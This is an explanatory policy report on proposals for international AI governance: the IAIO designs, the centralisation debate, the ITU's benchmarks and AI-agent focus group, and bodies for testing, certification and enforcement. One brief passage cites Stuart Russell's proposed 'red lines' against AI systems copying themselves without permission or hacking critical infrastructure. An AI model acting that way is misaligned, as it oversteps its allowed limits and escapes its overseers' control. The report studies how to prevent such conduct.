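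- The OECD had just opened an AI policy observatory and had long experience of setting standards, but it would have to find a way to represent countries outside its membership.
- UNESCO had members all over the world, but its AI project dealt with ethics, so it would need a wider mandate.
- The Global Governance on AI Roundtable, which met in Dubai, might attract countries that were wary of Western leadership. It was new and informal, with no established habits to hold it back.
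- GPAI had not started work, and they thought it too early to judge.

They wanted governments to lead whichever body took the role, so that it would influence national law and could become more formal later. They also wanted outside experts and interest groups to take part throughout, and the arrangement to reflect the existing balance of power. They said any new organisation should be based in a neutral country.

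Erdélyi had already left open the choice between a new and an existing organisation in *The case for a global AI framework*, an essay written before the observatory's launch. Erdélyi also asked there whether countries may still invoke sovereignty to justify national decisions that affect the whole world. The IAIO's soft start rests on the assumption that they will continue to.

Erdélyi and Goldsmith's 2020 paper warned of a problem they had seen in other groups, where experts recruited without clear objectives lost interest. GPAI later had much the same trouble, according to Wyckoff. It has since merged into the OECD's work, which joined two of the four candidates, but the combined group still does not represent the whole world.

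The abstract of the journal version, *Regulating artificial intelligence* (2022), no longer mentions a new agency. It proposes an "international AI governance framework" to lead efforts towards consistent rules, and adds a simplified assessment of different designs. Over four years the proposal moved from a particular organisation to a set of functions that several organisations might perform. This made it more realistic, but less clear about what an interested government should set up.

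### Is one central body better than many?

*Should Artificial Intelligence Governance be Centralised?* (Cihon, Maas and Kemp, 2020), a broader analysis published by the same conference, looked at what the history of other international institutions suggests for AI. It defines centralisation as the degree to which a single global institution coordinates, oversees or regulates a set of AI issues. Trade is highly centralised under the WTO, while environmental policy is spread over hundreds of agreements. Kerry and colleagues' network model would be at the decentralised end. All three authors had helped write a 2019 submission to a UN panel that called for specialised central agencies, so they were not hostile to centralisation.

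One argument for a central body is that it could have more political power. The WTO is so influential that negotiators of environmental treaties have avoided trade measures for fear of conflicting with its rules. Environmental policy has no comparable central body. From 1987 the Montreal Protocol, the treaty that protects the ozone layer, encouraged manufacturers to switch to hydrofluorocarbons, which are potent greenhouse gases. No institution had the authority to settle the conflict with climate policy, and governments took decades to amend the treaty. But as Cihon and colleagues acknowledge, some of the WTO's power may have come from American support.

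Efficiency is another argument for centralisation. Each separate environmental agreement has its own meetings, reports and secretariat, and poorer countries and charities struggle to keep up with them all. Cihon and colleagues saw the same problem starting in AI, where organisations also had to compete for scarce technical experts.

One argument against an international body is that large groups of countries are slow to agree. In 1947, 19 countries took eight months to agree on a 26% cut in tariffs. The Uruguay Round, which began in 1986, took 91 months to achieve a 38% cut among 125 parties. The comparison somewhat exaggerates the effect of numbers, since the later talks also covered services and intellectual property and created the WTO. Still, Cihon and colleagues point out that agreement on a new technology is especially hard when a few states have most of the stake in it and companies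 know more than governments, as is the case with AI.

A central body may also be brittle, meaning that it fails badly or cannot adapt. Critics accused the World Health Organization of giving companies undue influence over its response to the 2009 flu pandemic, and the International Labour Organization struggled to reform itself in the 1990s. Lobbyists can concentrate on one central body, and if it fails publicly, governments may lose faith in later, better proposals. However, a scattered system can also favor powerful companies, which can afford to send people to every meeting when smaller groups cannot. Cihon and colleagues conclude that brittleness depends mostly on design. Members can reduce it by renegotiating regularly, or with clauses that end a rule on a set date unless members renew it.

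Another difficulty is that strict rules drive countries away, so rules that every country accepts tend to be weak. Negotiators of the 2015 Paris Agreement on climate change limited its legal obligations so that the US president could join without a Senate vote, but the United States later left. Cihon and colleagues count this difficulty against centralisation, but suggest that a smaller group of important countries could first agree on one part of the problem.

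This difficulty has grown since they wrote. In 2026 the UN General Assembly approved a 40-member scientific panel on AI over strong American objections, Newsday reported. The Trump administration regards governance of AI by an international body as an impediment to innovation, according to *What the UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Reveals About Global Power*, from the Washington think tank CSIS. Because the administration objected to a scientific panel, it is unlikely to welcome inspectors.

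Forum shopping is the practice of taking an issue to whichever institution is likely to give the best result. Rich countries moved talks on intellectual property from a UN trade and development body to the World Intellectual Property Organization and then to the WTO, despite protests from developing countries. But campaigners against landmines also changed forums, after slow talks under an existing weapons convention, and got a treaty banning the mines. Cihon and colleagues therefore don't conclude that forum shopping is good or bad in general. A well-designed central body could discourage it, but that would sometimes protect a forum that is making no progress.

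They are equally undecided about coordination. Separate institutions sometimes organise themselves, as when the GATT and many smaller trade agreements came together in the WTO, but this took decades. GPAI's merger with the OECD's programme was faster but much smaller.

They thought a powerful, adaptable organisation with a manageable mandate could be beneficial, but a badly designed one could be "a fate worse than fragmentation", because governments would be stuck with it. For now, they recommended that the OECD's observatory or a UN coordinating board regularly review whether AI institutions contradict one another, whether they cooperate, and whether anyone is filling the gaps. They also warned that the real obstacle might be rivalry between states, which a new structure would not remove.

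### Which parts of the IAIO survive?

Cihon and colleagues cite the IAIO as an example of a central body but don't assess it. By their criteria, its strongest feature is its informal start, because governments could set it up without years of treaty negotiations and reluctant states would have less reason to stay out. But it would also have less political power, since the WTO's influence over other negotiations came from binding rules. Countries can also ignore a non-binding forum or set up a rival, as China has done with its World AI Cooperation Organization.

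A single forum would still help poorer countries, but only if it replaced some of the existing ones. In 2018 Erdélyi and Goldsmith could reasonably assume there was little to replace. In 2020 they preferred adapting an existing organisation, which fits the evidence better now.

The breadth of the original plan is harder to defend. Erdélyi and Goldsmith discussed topics from self-driving cars to autonomous weapons, and left the IAIO's precise scope to be decided later. Cihon and colleagues suggest a central body could cover a connected set of issues, such as military uses or the large-scale computing power behind advanced AI. A body that wrote standards for reporting incidents, for instance, would not have to wait for an agreement on weapons.

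The plan to include industry still makes sense if civil society groups are added. Companies have expertise that governments lack, but Cihon and colleagues warn that companies may capture an institution if civil society does not challenge them. The 2018 list of participants includes government, industry and universities but no consumer or human rights groups.

The weakest part of the 2018 plan is the path from non-binding to binding rules. The WTO opened in 1995, nearly half a century after the GATT, and AI companies release new models every few months. The plan sets no date for members to reconsider the IAIO's powers. Members could agree at the outset to review those powers every two or three years, with the option of binding rules on one subject for those willing to accept them. The countries with the leading AI companies could still decline to accept those rules.

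## What has the ITU proposed, and what can it do itself?

The ITU is the UN agency for digital technologies. Governments founded it in Paris in 1865 as the International Telegraph Union, because telegraph systems had worked only within national borders. It now coordinates the use of radio frequencies and satellite orbits and writes technical standards for communications. Its members are 194 states and more than 1,000 companies, universities and other organisations, according to ITU (2026).

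Unlike the think-tank authors and academics, the ITU already has a treaty, staff and a budget. Since 2024 its leaders have urged governments to coordinate their approaches to AI and to use ITU standards. They have not called for a new agency or for powers to enforce rules.

### How members adopt a standard

The ITU has more than 6,000 standards in force, which it calls Recommendations. ITU's *Proceedings of the World Telecommunication Standardization Assembly* (2022) explains that an assembly of members meets every four years to decide what to work on, and study groups then write the texts. For many technical subjects, members use a faster route called the alternative approval process. A study group first agrees that a draft is ready, which is called consent. Members then have a few weeks to comment, and the draft becomes a Recommendation if nobody raises a serious objection.

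ITU Recommendations are voluntary until a country adopts them in national law, as the agency states. The ITU also has binding treaties. Under one of them, the telecommunication regulations, Recommendations expressly do not have the same legal status as the treaty, but operators should follow the relevant ones "to the greatest extent practicable".

The ITU's standards are widely followed, which it attributes to their quality and to their letting networks connect with one another. As with internet protocols, a phone company that ignored them would cut itself off from other networks, but an AI developer loses nothing comparable by ignoring a benchmark.

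### What its leaders have asked for

On 29 May 2024 the ITU held its first AI Governance Day, subtitled "From Principles to Implementation". About 200 senior people from governments, companies, universities and civil society took part in the morning discussions. The ITU's report on the event, *AI Governance Day*, found that AI principles were often too abstract to apply directly.

It also described an "AI governance paradox", in which the tools for monitoring and controlling AI, and not only the law, lag behind the technology. A government can therefore pass a sensible law and still be unable to measure whether a developer obeys it. The report considered computing power easier to measure than data or algorithms. The paradox does not apply to every rule. For example, officials need no new technology to tell whether a company reported an incident within 15 days of discovering it.

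Some of the invited experts wanted much more than the ITU did. At a press briefing before the event, Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, said there was a severe lack of enforceable ways to stop people building unsafe AI. He wanted standards to require mathematical proof that a system would not cross certain "red lines", such as copying itself without permission or hacking critical infrastructure. Robert Trager of the Centre for the Governance of AI warned that developers might avoid regulation by changing jurisdictions, according to ITU's *Moving AI governance from principles to practice*.

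In *AI Governance Day* (2024), the ITU's secretary-general, Doreen Bogdan-Martin, said that any governance effort needs technical standards, respect for human rights and inclusion, and help for countries with little technical capacity. She claimed a "key role" for the ITU in technical standards, and thought the UN as a whole should help ensure that power over AI is shared fairly. She also cited an ITU survey in which 85% of member states had no AI regulations or policies.

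In July 2025 Bogdan-Martin called for "a global approach" to regulating AI and said it was urgent to get the right framework in place. She declined to comment on a plan to cut AI regulation that the US government had just published. Her remarks were more modest than the headlines, which made them sound like a demand for world regulation. She wanted the European, Chinese and American approaches "to dialogue", and said governments still had to work out "how much regulation, how little regulation, is needed", according to Hürriyet Daily News' *UN tech chief calls for ‘urgent’ global approach on AI rules*.

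She also repeated the figure of 85%, this time for countries without AI "policies or strategies". A year earlier the same figure had referred to countries without AI regulation, so it is best read as a rough sign that most countries had little in place.

A year later, in *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance*, Bogdan-Martin (2026) again offered support without asking for new powers. The ITU and UNESCO had coordinated the secretariat for the UN's first Global Dialogue, and she promised that the ITU would keep supporting it.

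The ITU's member states gave it somewhat more to do on AI at the Plenipotentiary Conference, its highest decision-making body, in Doha in November 2026. They agreed to promote "the secure and interoperable use of AI technologies", support international AI standards and help developing countries build skills (Gibson, 2026, *Governments strengthen global cooperation on digital technologies*). The announced priorities include no power to test or inspect anything. The members also re-elected Bogdan-Martin with 164 of 173 votes (Pham, *ITU re-elects Doreen Bogdan-Martin for second term as secretary-general*), so her approach will probably last another four years.

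A much larger role would meet resistance. Before the conference, governments disagreed about how far the ITU should be involved in running the internet. The Internet Society, a non-profit, opposed extending the ITU's remit into areas that other technical bodies already handle, according to CircleID's *ITU Sets Four-Year Priorities for Network Resilience, Connectivity and AI Standards*. The ITU has not said publicly how members settled the disagreement, and only authorised users can read the conference's provisional Final Acts. A proposal for the ITU to regulate AI would raise the same objection, although this dispute was not about AI.

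### Summits and standards

The ITU has held its AI for Good summits since 2017, at first to find uses of AI that would help poorer countries. Bogdan-Martin described the sharper focus on governance as new in 2024. The 2026 summit and a related forum drew over 12,000 people from 177 countries, according to ITU's *AI for Good and WSIS Forum 2026 close with global push* (2026). The events included start-up and robotics competitions as well as policy debates.

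The ITU also does coordination work that gets less attention. With UNESCO, it leads a working group of almost 50 UN bodies. It compiles a yearly list of the UN's AI projects, which grew from 406 in 2023 to 729 in 2024, according to ITU (2025). It holds annual standards summits with the two other main international standards bodies, ISO and IEC. In July 2025 it launched the AI Standards Exchange Database, which collects AI standards so that people can find them. A small regulator may find this list more useful than another set of principles.

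The ITU often cites its count of AI standards, which rose from over 200 in May 2024 to over 470 by November 2025. The count includes standards still in development, and many of the standards counted have little to do with AI principles. The ITU's own examples include work on using AI to manage phone networks and run smart cities. Other work is closer to the principles, such as standards for measuring AI's greenhouse gas emissions. The total shows that the ITU's members can produce many standards, but not how many would help a regulator judge whether a model is safe.

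### A benchmark from proposal to use

One of the 470, Recommendation F.748.44, does deal directly with the most general AI models. It sets out how to benchmark foundation models, which are large models that developers can adapt to many tasks. A benchmark is a fixed set of tests for comparing models.

According to ITU's *Assessment criteria for foundation models* (2025), the proposal entered the work programme in June 2024. It covers six qualities: understanding, generation, reasoning, knowledge, reliability and robustness. None of these concerns dangerous abilities, such as helping someone make a weapon. The proposal also covers the choice of test data and tools, and both automated and manual evaluation. Its stated aim is to help companies improve their models and help customers choose between them.

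| Step | Who acts | What happened, or would have to happen |
|---|---|---|
| Proposal | Members of a study group | Entered the work programme on 19 June 2024 |
| Consent | Study Group 21 | Agreed that the draft was ready on 24 January 2025 |
| Approval | ITU members | Approved on 16 March 2025 |
| Testing system | A state-backed Chinese academy and partners | Launched an international initiative in July 2026 |
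| Voluntary use | Developers, testers and customers | Would have to run the tests and publish or rely on the results |
| Binding use | A legislature, a regulator or a buyer | Would have to require the tests in a law, a licence or a contract |

The ITU finished its part in nine months, which is quick for an organisation of 194 states, but turning the text into a working test took longer. Stokel-Walker (2026) reports in *Can the United Nations Bring the World Together on AI?* that the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology leads that effort, which its backers describe as global public infrastructure for evaluating AI.

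Suppose the Kenyan government wanted to use the benchmark when buying an AI system for its hospitals. It could require every bidder to submit results, and the contract would bind the winning company. But Kenya would still have to decide what score was good enough, who should run the tests, and what would happen if the model later performed worse. If it wanted the rule to cover private hospitals too, it would need a law or regulation. The ITU could advise on all of these steps but could not take any of them for Kenya.

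In December 2025, members approved a broader standard, F.748.77. CADE's *ITU publishes new standard for assessing AI foundation models* describes it as a general framework for evaluating performance, reliability and security. It too is binding only if a government or a customer requires it.

### Identity and trust for AI agents

In July 2026 the ITU announced a focus group on AI agents, which are systems that carry out tasks on someone's behalf. A focus group does the research that comes before a standard. Anyone from an ITU member country can join the group for free. The ITU scheduled the opening meeting for November 2026 in Paris and another for January 2027 in Geneva.

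If an AI agent asks a bank to pay a supplier, the bank needs to know which agent it is, who authorised it, how much it may spend, and whether anyone has withdrawn the permission. The group's terms of reference, published by the ITU, list ways to record such permissions, keep checking an agent's behaviour and withdraw trust from it. They also suggest studying when a person should step in and what records an auditor would need. One suggestion is to adapt X.509, an existing ITU standard for the digital certificates that browsers use to check a website's identity.

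This partly puts two principles, accountability and human oversight, into practice. However, the same terms exclude "AI governance" and leave the content of digital identity to each country. The group can therefore design a way for a person to stop an agent, but it can't decide when the law should require one.

The focus group reports to Study Group 17, which deals with security. Study Group 17 would have to write a Recommendation, and members would have to approve it, before any government or company could adopt it. According to The Next Web's *UN’s digital agency launches an initiative to make AI agents trustworthy* (2026), companies will meanwhile set their own de facto standards, and China has already issued national ones.

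Even so, the ITU's usual method probably suits agents better than benchmarks. Agents from different companies will have to recognise one another, much as phone networks do. Banks and shops might turn away a developer's agents for failing to prove their identity, without any inspector being involved.

### The AI for Good Global Commission

The ITU also launched a commission of political and business leaders that July. Paul Kagame, Rwanda's president, and Marc Benioff, the head of the software company Salesforce, co-chair it. Bogdan-Martin is vice-chair and the ITU provides the secretariat. Its more than 40 members include Jack Clark of Anthropic, Jensen Huang of Nvidia and the heads of Amazon and Cohere, along with officials from countries such as Nigeria and Singapore, according to Axios' *UN launches "AI for Good" commission* (2026).

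*About the Commission* lists the AI for Good Global Commission's three tasks as convening, examining and advocating. Members meet once a year and issue "calls to action" on trust in AI, access to it and its use on global problems. They are to examine what sort of intervention would make developers behave responsibly, but they cannot make rules. The commission is a convening body under the classification of international bodies used earlier.

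Axios doubted that such a varied group could agree on concrete goals, and thought it might do best at bringing AI to people without internet access. President Kagame seemed aware of the risk. According to his website, he said at the launch that "the objective isn't just to have a conversation" and that what members agreed had to lead to practical outcomes.

The commission is modeled on the Broadband Commission, which the ITU and UNESCO set up in 2010. Stokel-Walker takes that body as a warning, because about a quarter of humanity was still offline after 15 years of advocacy. That seems a little harsh, since no commission could have laid the cables itself, and billions of people did get online. But the Broadband Commission's contribution to that growth is hard to determine, and the AI commission's effect will be too unless it sets targets that outsiders can check.

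### Are binding global rules achievable?

Stokel-Walker reports that Tomas Lamanauskas, the ITU's deputy secretary-general, said on a panel at the July 2026 summit that genuinely binding global frameworks were essentially unachievable in the current political climate. That leaves "national frameworks applied globally" and company policies that apply to users wherever they live. Apart from the quoted phrase, this is Stokel-Walker's paraphrase, so Lamanauskas may have put it more or less strongly.

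This is a judgement about politics in 2026, and it does not rule out binding rules later or among a smaller group of countries. It is hard to dispute, given that the United States objected even to a UN scientific panel. But "national frameworks applied globally" would suit Kenya much less well than the EU and California, whose rules already have effects abroad.

Consistent with the panel remark, Lamanauskas said in a podcast interview, which Mukherjee summarised, that national governments are mostly responsible for enforcement and that the ITU helps them with it. If many countries wrote the same ITU standard into their own laws, companies would face something close to a global rule without a global treaty. In November 2026, members elected Adel Darwish to succeed Lamanauskas, according to ITU's *Press Releases, Media Advisories and Statements* (2026), and Darwish may take a different view.

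### Is the ITU suited to the job?

The best reason to use the ITU is that almost every country already belongs to it, including the United States, China and the many states outside the G7 and OECD. It also has a long record of getting rivals to agree on technical details. Lamanauskas gave the example of GSM and CDMA, competing mobile-phone systems that eventually gave way to common standards. The example is only partly reassuring, because phone companies had a stronger commercial reason to converge than AI developers do. But Philippe Metzger, who heads the IEC, told Stokel-Walker that following international standards brings credibility and access to markets.

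Critics say agreement takes too long. Annalena Baerbock, the president of the UN General Assembly, told the 2026 summit that finding agreement among 193 states was "almost impossible", and Metzger also thought consensus had become much harder to reach. The ITU did finish F.748.44 in nine months, but members have little reason to fight over a benchmark that nobody has to use. They would probably argue for longer over a standard that several large countries planned to write into law.

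Rivalry between states affects even the technical work. Chinese institutions lead the benchmark's testing system and a second new focus group, on robots and other "embodied" AI. Stokel-Walker observes that whoever writes the benchmarks decides what counts as safe and trustworthy. Arnaud Taddei, who chairs Study Group 17 and works for the American chip company Broadcom, partly blamed the West, complaining that Western executives no longer know what the ITU is, while their Chinese counterparts have planned and organised themselves.

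Western companies and governments could remedy this fairly simply by sending people. Debora Comparin of the French company Thales co-chairs the group on agents, which shows that this can work. But if the leading American developers stay away from the benchmark, it may become a standard mainly for Chinese models.

An open letter to Bogdan-Martin complained that the new commission had no members from civil society or universities, and said that states and companies alone should not shape AI governance. One signatory, Sonia Livingstone of the London School of Economics, argued that groups working with vulnerable people are the first to hear how AI harms them. The commission says that more members will join and broaden its range of views. It makes no rules, so companies can't use it to write their own, but they can still influence which problems governments take up first. A commission that studies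 how far to intervene in AI development should include people who don't profit from it.

Finally, the ITU has no power to inspect. Anyone with access to a public model can run a benchmark on it, often without the developer's help, but testing unreleased models or examining a company's logs after an accident requires legal authority like that of the EU's AI Office. The ITU's defenders can reply that most countries have no such office and could not quickly design their own tests. A ready-made standard would save them years of work, provided they then passed a law to use it and could persuade developers abroad to comply.

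## What would an operational body do?

An operational body would put AI principles into practice day to day. Most detailed designs for an international body of this kind date from 2023 and 2024. They divide the work differently, but seven tasks recur: assessing the science, setting standards, testing models, collecting incident reports, certifying, enforcing, and spreading access to AI.

### The main designs

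*International Institutions for Advanced AI* (Ho et al., 2023) lists eight functions and groups them into four possible institutions. A Commission on Frontier AI would seek scientific consensus. An Advanced AI Governance Organization would set safety standards, help countries apply them, and perhaps monitor compliance. A Frontier AI Collaborative would give poorer countries access to leading systems, and an AI Safety Project would do technical research. Existing organisations could take on any of these roles.

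The widest survey, Maas and Villalobos's *International AI Institutions*, reviews 49 proposals. One is Gary Marcus and Anka Reuel's 2023 call for a neutral International Agency for AI, which would convene experts and develop technical and policy tools for safe and peaceful AI. Maas and Villalobos class it with bodies that build political agreement rather than those that enforce rules, although its name recalls the IAEA. Another proposal, the Carnegie Council for Ethics in International Affairs' 2023 framework, combines a Global AI Observatory, which would collect facts about AI, with a neutral technical organisation, which would identify the most widely accepted laws, practices and standards.

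The UN's advisory body, the HLAB, had 39 members from 33 countries, according to the United Nations' *About the UN Secretary-General's High-level Advisory Body on AI*. Its interim report, *Governing AI for Humanity* (2023), ranks seven functions by how "hard" an institution each one needs, from scientific assessment, the softest, to compliance, the hardest. The report also estimates how long governments would take to set up 15 narrower tasks.

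| Task | What the body needs | Nearest item on the HLAB's list | HLAB's estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assess the science | Experts, and data from companies | Scientific assessment | 6–12 months |
| Set standards | Technical staff, and agreement among members | Standard setting | 12–24 months |
| Test models | Access to models before release | Risk classification | 6–12 months |
| Collect incident reports | A duty to report, and secure channels | Stabilization and response | Over 36 months |
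| Certify | A right to examine a company or a regulator | Monitoring and verification | Over 36 months |
| Enforce | Binding rules, or control of a market | Enforcement | Over 36 months |
| Spread access | Money, computing power and models to share | Access to benefits | 12–24 months |

The HLAB published these estimates in December 2023, so even if governments had started at once, the hardest tasks would still be unfinished three years later. The estimate for classifying models looks optimistic because it covers "upcoming" models, which companies would first have to show to outsiders.

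A few people helped write several of the designs. The most detailed one, in *International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023), has twelve authors, including Ho, Reuel and Villalobos. Similarities between the designs are therefore weak evidence that independent experts agree.

### Assessing the science

Staff would convene researchers, review what they know and write reports for governments. The HLAB first suggested a report every six months. In its final report, also called *Governing AI for Humanity* (2024), it instead proposed an annual survey, quarterly digests and extra reports when a new risk appears. The Carnegie Council's observatory would also keep a register of important AI systems and offer countries model laws.

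This task requires information but no power over anyone. Climate scientists can measure the atmosphere themselves, whereas AI researchers often depend on companies for data about the companies' products. The HLAB wanted "arrangements with companies" to obtain this information but did not say what should happen if a company refused.

There may also be too little research to draw on. Ho and colleagues noted that the climate panel's latest assessment had 234 authors from 66 states and drew on 14,000 papers, but they knew of no comparable literature on the risks of advanced AI. They suggested that a commission organise conferences and publish research agendas to encourage more research. Politics is another danger, especially if governments nominate the experts. Ho and colleagues doubted that a commission with members from all over the world would reach consensus, and thought smaller, less formal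 panels might respond faster. A report that set out where experts disagree would still be useful to a government that otherwise has to rely on what developers say.

### Setting standards

Standards staff would define terms, write tests and revise them as models improve. According to the HLAB, the main standards bodies had adopted 117 AI standards by mid-2024, up from three in 2018, but had no agreed definitions of fairness, safety or transparency. The HLAB proposed an exchange that would keep a register of definitions and standards, debate their quality and identify gaps. The exchange would need engineers but not legal powers, and most of those engineers work for the companies that would have to follow the standards.

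Deciding which systems a standard covers is difficult. Many rules use a threshold of computing power, such as the 10²⁶ operations in California's SB 53. But Ho and colleagues cite estimates that the computing power needed to reach a given level of performance falls about tenfold every two years. On that trend, a model that takes 10²⁶ operations to build today would take 10²⁴ in four years, well below the threshold. A standards body could keep lowering the threshold, but it would then cover more and more developers, many of them small. It could also test for dangerous abilities directly, which is more precise but costs more.

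Standards can also arrive too late, since international bodies work slowly and a leading model may be out of date within a year. Ho and colleagues suggested working with faster expert groups and letting a few countries deal with urgent risks first. One researcher cited by Maas and Villalobos found that American and Chinese engineers readily work together on technical standards despite their countries' rivalry, but that their governments are much less willing to agree on ethical ones. It may therefore be easier to agree on how to measure whether a model can write malware than on what counts as fair.

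### Testing models

Testers try to make a model do things it should not. Some need only the access any customer has. Trager and colleagues explain that others need to see the model's internal workings or its training environment. To test models before release, an international body would need the developer's consent or a law in the developer's country.

Deeper access increases the risk of theft. Testers may learn a company's training methods, and hackers may copy whatever data the testers store. This worries governments as well as companies, because a rival state could use what it learned to build its own systems. Trager and colleagues point out that many tests carry little of this risk. Outsiders don't need to know how a developer trained a model to check whether it discriminates or gives instructions for committing terrorism.

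Passing a test can give false reassurance about a model if people later add tools to it or train it further. An international testing body would also compete for scarce staff. Ho and colleagues feared that the AI Safety Project they proposed might draw safety researchers away from the companies where they could do the most good.

### Collecting incident reports

An incident desk would receive reports, check them, look for patterns and warn other countries. The Carnegie Council's observatory would include a global database with a standard reporting form. The HLAB more cautiously suggested that governments use a twice-yearly dialogue to volunteer information about serious incidents that had stretched or overwhelmed their own agencies. Governments could draw lessons there from an attack on hospitals, but the meeting would probably come too late to help stop it.

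A more ambitious proposal, by the researcher Gutierrez, borrows from Interpol. According to Maas and Villalobos, its secretariat would issue "red notices" about dangerous systems, and a developer who thought a notice unfair could appeal to an arbitration board. Allowing appeals is sensible, because a mistaken warning could ruin a small company.

This would work only if national laws required companies to report incidents and let officials pass the reports abroad, which SB 53 does not provide for. Companies may hide incidents for fear of lawsuits, and governments to avoid embarrassment. The desk could also cause harm if it leaked details of a weakness that others could exploit.

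### Certifying companies or states

A certifier checks companies or states against a standard and publishes the result. In the Forest Stewardship Council's system, which certifies companies, independent auditors inspect timber firms, another organisation checks the auditors, and customers pay more for certified wood. A body that certifies states would check whether a government regulates its own companies properly.

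Trager and colleagues chose to certify states. Their International AI Organization (IAIO) would not license any company or approve any model, and it has little in common with Erdélyi and Goldsmith's discussion forum of the same name. It would cover only civilian AI, and mainly frontier models. The authors put civilian AI first because private companies were building most of the leading systems and because arms control is slow. The system has five steps:

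1. The IAIO works with national regulators and industry to write minimum standards for how a state should oversee AI.
2. Each participating state writes the standards into its own law and gives a regulator the power to enforce them.
3. The IAIO audits the state. It checks both the law and whether the regulator actually enforces it, and certifies the state if it passes.
4. Participating states ban imports of goods if anyone in the supply chain used AI from an uncertified state.
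5. They also refuse to export AI chips and other important inputs to uncertified states.

The authors give an example of such standards, which might include three kinds of licence. A developer would need one for any model trained with more than a set number of operations, perhaps 10²⁴, and would have to describe the data, hardware and training method in advance. The developer or an outside tester would then assess the risks, and the regulator would control how the developer released the model. Companies that train such models would also need a licence, which would depend on their security and past conduct. Data centres with more than about 1,000 advanced chips would need the third kind. They would have to account for the chips they bought, refuse unlicensed developers and report customers who were training frontier models. A developer hiding a project from the regulator would therefore also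 have to hide it from its data centre, or find one willing to break the law.

Trade restrictions usually suffer from free riding. Each member wants uncertified states to face pressure but would prefer that other members give up the trade. Trager and colleagues suggest making the restrictions a condition of certification, so that a state that kept buying from uncertified suppliers would lose its own certificate. Governments would then have to make an effort to avoid enforcing the rules. They acknowledge that this stricter version would be harder to launch and might collapse if a large market left.

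A country such as Kenya might not be able to afford a specialist regulator. It could ask the IAIO to monitor companies on its territory, while its own authorities imposed any penalties.

The main advantage of certifying states is that it helps keep developers' methods secret. American officials would examine American companies and Chinese officials would examine Chinese ones, so no international inspector would need to see those methods. The protection is incomplete, because whoever writes the standards has to know roughly what the best developers can do. A state could recommend a standard without giving its reasons, but other members would find the recommendation less persuasive.

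The IAIO proposal left the body's legal form open because the major powers disagree more about AI than about aviation or nuclear proliferation. It could be a UN agency, a non-profit or a public-private partnership. The proposal suggested reserving some board seats for the states with the most advanced AI industries, as the IAEA does for nuclear technology, while still giving other states a voice. According to the proposal, the import and export rules would probably survive a challenge at the World Trade Organization. WTO members may restrict trade to protect life and health if the measure is necessary. Judges would weigh how important the goal is, how much the measure contributes to it, how far it restricts trade and whether a less restrictive measure would work.

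### What the IAIO borrows from aviation

The closest precedent is the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), a UN agency. ICAO sets minimum safety standards, audits how well each state oversees its airlines and airports, and publishes the results. It cannot ground a plane, but the US Federal Aviation Administration assesses for itself whether governments meet ICAO standards, and can bar a country's airlines from the United States if its government does not. China recognises foreign crew licences only if they meet the same standards. A state that wants its airlines to fly to large markets therefore has a strong reason to comply.

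ICAO also helps states that fail its audits. After a 2016 audit found a serious problem in Kyrgyzstan, experts from Georgia, Turkey, Ukraine and the United States trained officials there, and Kyrgyzstan fixed the problem. An AI body that could only punish would probably drive poorer countries away.

Trager and colleagues note that the world had 41 civil aviation accidents in 1944, the year governments founded ICAO, and 23 in 2019, although passenger numbers had grown many thousandfold. Better aircraft and navigation must explain much of this. They also report that compliance with the Financial Action Task Force's recommendations on money laundering rose from 36% of countries in 2012 to 76% in 2022, but acknowledge that it is hard to tell whether money laundering fell. The figures show that audits and market pressure can change national rules, but they are weaker evidence that the rules work.

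AI differs from aviation in ways that weaken the comparison. The HLAB observed that aviation is a mature technology whose civilian and military uses are easy to separate, and that neither is true of general-purpose AI. A country can also refuse to let an airliner land, whereas a model can reach users over the internet. Customs officers can find a crate of chips, but they can't tell which model was used to help design a washing machine. Trager and colleagues concede that software is harder to control than physical goods and that export controls would have to adapt.

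A larger difficulty is that the system puts the most pressure on states that need foreign markets and the least on the United States, which leads the industry. According to their report, private investment in AI in the United States was about $47 billion in 2022, more than in the next 14 countries combined. If the United States refused certification, members would have to remove American AI from their supply chains or abandon the rule. If the United States joined, the IAIO could still work well among states that want access to the American market, but it is much less likely to persuade a reluctant United States to join.

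### Enforcing

Enforcement staff would investigate breaches, hear from the accused party and decide on a response. The mildest response is to publicise the failure, as the Financial Action Task Force does with its blacklist. Market restrictions, as proposed for the IAIO, are stronger. Rumman Chowdhury, an AI ethics researcher, proposed a global body that could order companies to change a generative AI system or stop using it, according to Maas and Villalobos. Another writer would refer extreme cases to the UN Security Council, which can authorise force.

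Each step up requires governments to give up more authority. A body needs little formal power to publish its opinion of a state, but it can order a company to stop only if national courts will back the order. The Security Council route is flawed because the United States and China, as permanent members, could each veto any decision against itself or its companies. Trager and colleagues also thought the process too slow and political for AI.

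In its interim report, the HLAB wrote that it could not rule out a need for binding global rules, and that non-binding ones might also help. The UN's announcement of the report (2023) went further and listed "developing binding accountability norms" as one of the proposed functions. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (2024) leaves an international institution's powers and its response to violations to future research.

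Selective enforcement would be a serious failure too. If a body punished small states for breaches it tolerated in large ones, the small states would have good reason to leave. Where countries review one another, reviewers may also go easy on their allies. *Responsible AI Governance* (2024), a response to the interim report, recommends independent reviewers, checks on conflicts of interest and a pool of reviewers that is fair to countries with less access to expertise.

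### Spreading access

Unlike the other tasks, this one is meant to help people use AI. Staff would buy or borrow computing power, train officials and researchers, collect data in neglected languages and negotiate with companies for cheaper models. The HLAB reported that none of the world's 100 largest computing clusters capable of training large models was in a developing country. It proposed a network of training centres and a global fund, which might pay for small models that advise farmers in their own language. It did not promise poorer countries the most advanced computing power, which even rich countries struggle to get.

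Such a programme needs money and willing partners more than legal power. Ho and colleagues based their proposed Frontier AI Collaborative partly on Gavi, the international vaccine partnership, because Gavi negotiates bulk purchases for poor countries. They doubted that access alone would help much in places without reliable internet, trained staff or local companies. The most capable models may also be dangerous if misused, so the Collaborative might have to exclude some countries or offer weaker systems.

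A government that gains little from inspections might still accept them in return for access to computing power and models, much as states accept IAEA safeguards partly in return for help with civilian nuclear technology. But a body that both enforces rules and provides help has to be willing to withdraw that help from a country that breaks the rules, even if hospitals there depend on it.

### Why the HLAB did not recommend an agency

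The HLAB's instructions allowed it to recommend a new international agency, with details of its functions, form and timing, but it decided not to. In the final report, the members wrote that nobody had yet made the case for an agency with powers to monitor, verify and enforce, and that governments had little interest in an expensive new organisation. They looked for steps that governments could take within about a year, and proposed a small AI office in the UN Secretariat to support the scientific panel, dialogue and other programmes.

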